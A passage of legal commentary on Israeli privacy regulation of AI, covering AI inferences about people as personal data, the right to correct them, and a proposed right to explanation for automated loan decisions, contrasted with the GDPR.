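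The Authority treats an AI system's conclusion about a particular person as personal data, even if the person never supplied the information. It relies on the interim report of a government team on AI in finance, whose final report, *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי*, appeared in December 2025. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler doubt that every inference relates to an identifiable person. Their objection is reasonable for a prediction about a whole group of customers, but much less persuasive for a credit score attached to a named customer, the kind of output the interim report addressed.

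If the output is personal data in a database, the person it describes can ask to see it and to have it corrected when it is wrong. The Authority says the right to correction may extend to the algorithm if there is no other way to stop it from repeating the error. This suggests that a controller could sometimes filter out the false statement instead of retraining the model. The draft does not explain how reliable the filter would have to be. If a database includes data from the European Economic Area, the controller must also have a procedure for keeping its data accurate, without waiting for a complaint.

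A person can correct their data and still not know why a bank's system refused them a loan. In January 2025, Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* listed a transparency requirement and restrictions on direct-mail databases among the Israeli rules relevant to profiling and automated decisions. Aridor Hershkovitz proposes a right to an explanation when a decision affects someone's legal rights or duties and rests wholly or mainly on automated processing of personal data. She wants to spare people the Kafkaesque situation of being unable to understand a decision about them. Controllers would have to consider which personal details their systems use and make them accessible, though the explanation would only have to be proportionate.

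The GDPR, in contrast, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception applies, the person can still ask for human involvement, give their view and contest the decision. Scholars disagree about whether the GDPR also gives the person a right to an explanation.

Aridor Hershkovitz's proposal is weaker in one respect, because it would allow fully automated decisions. But it would also cover decisions that rest mainly on automated processing, such as those of a bank clerk who nearly always follows the system's recommendation. The bank could not avoid explaining a refusal just by having the clerk approve it.
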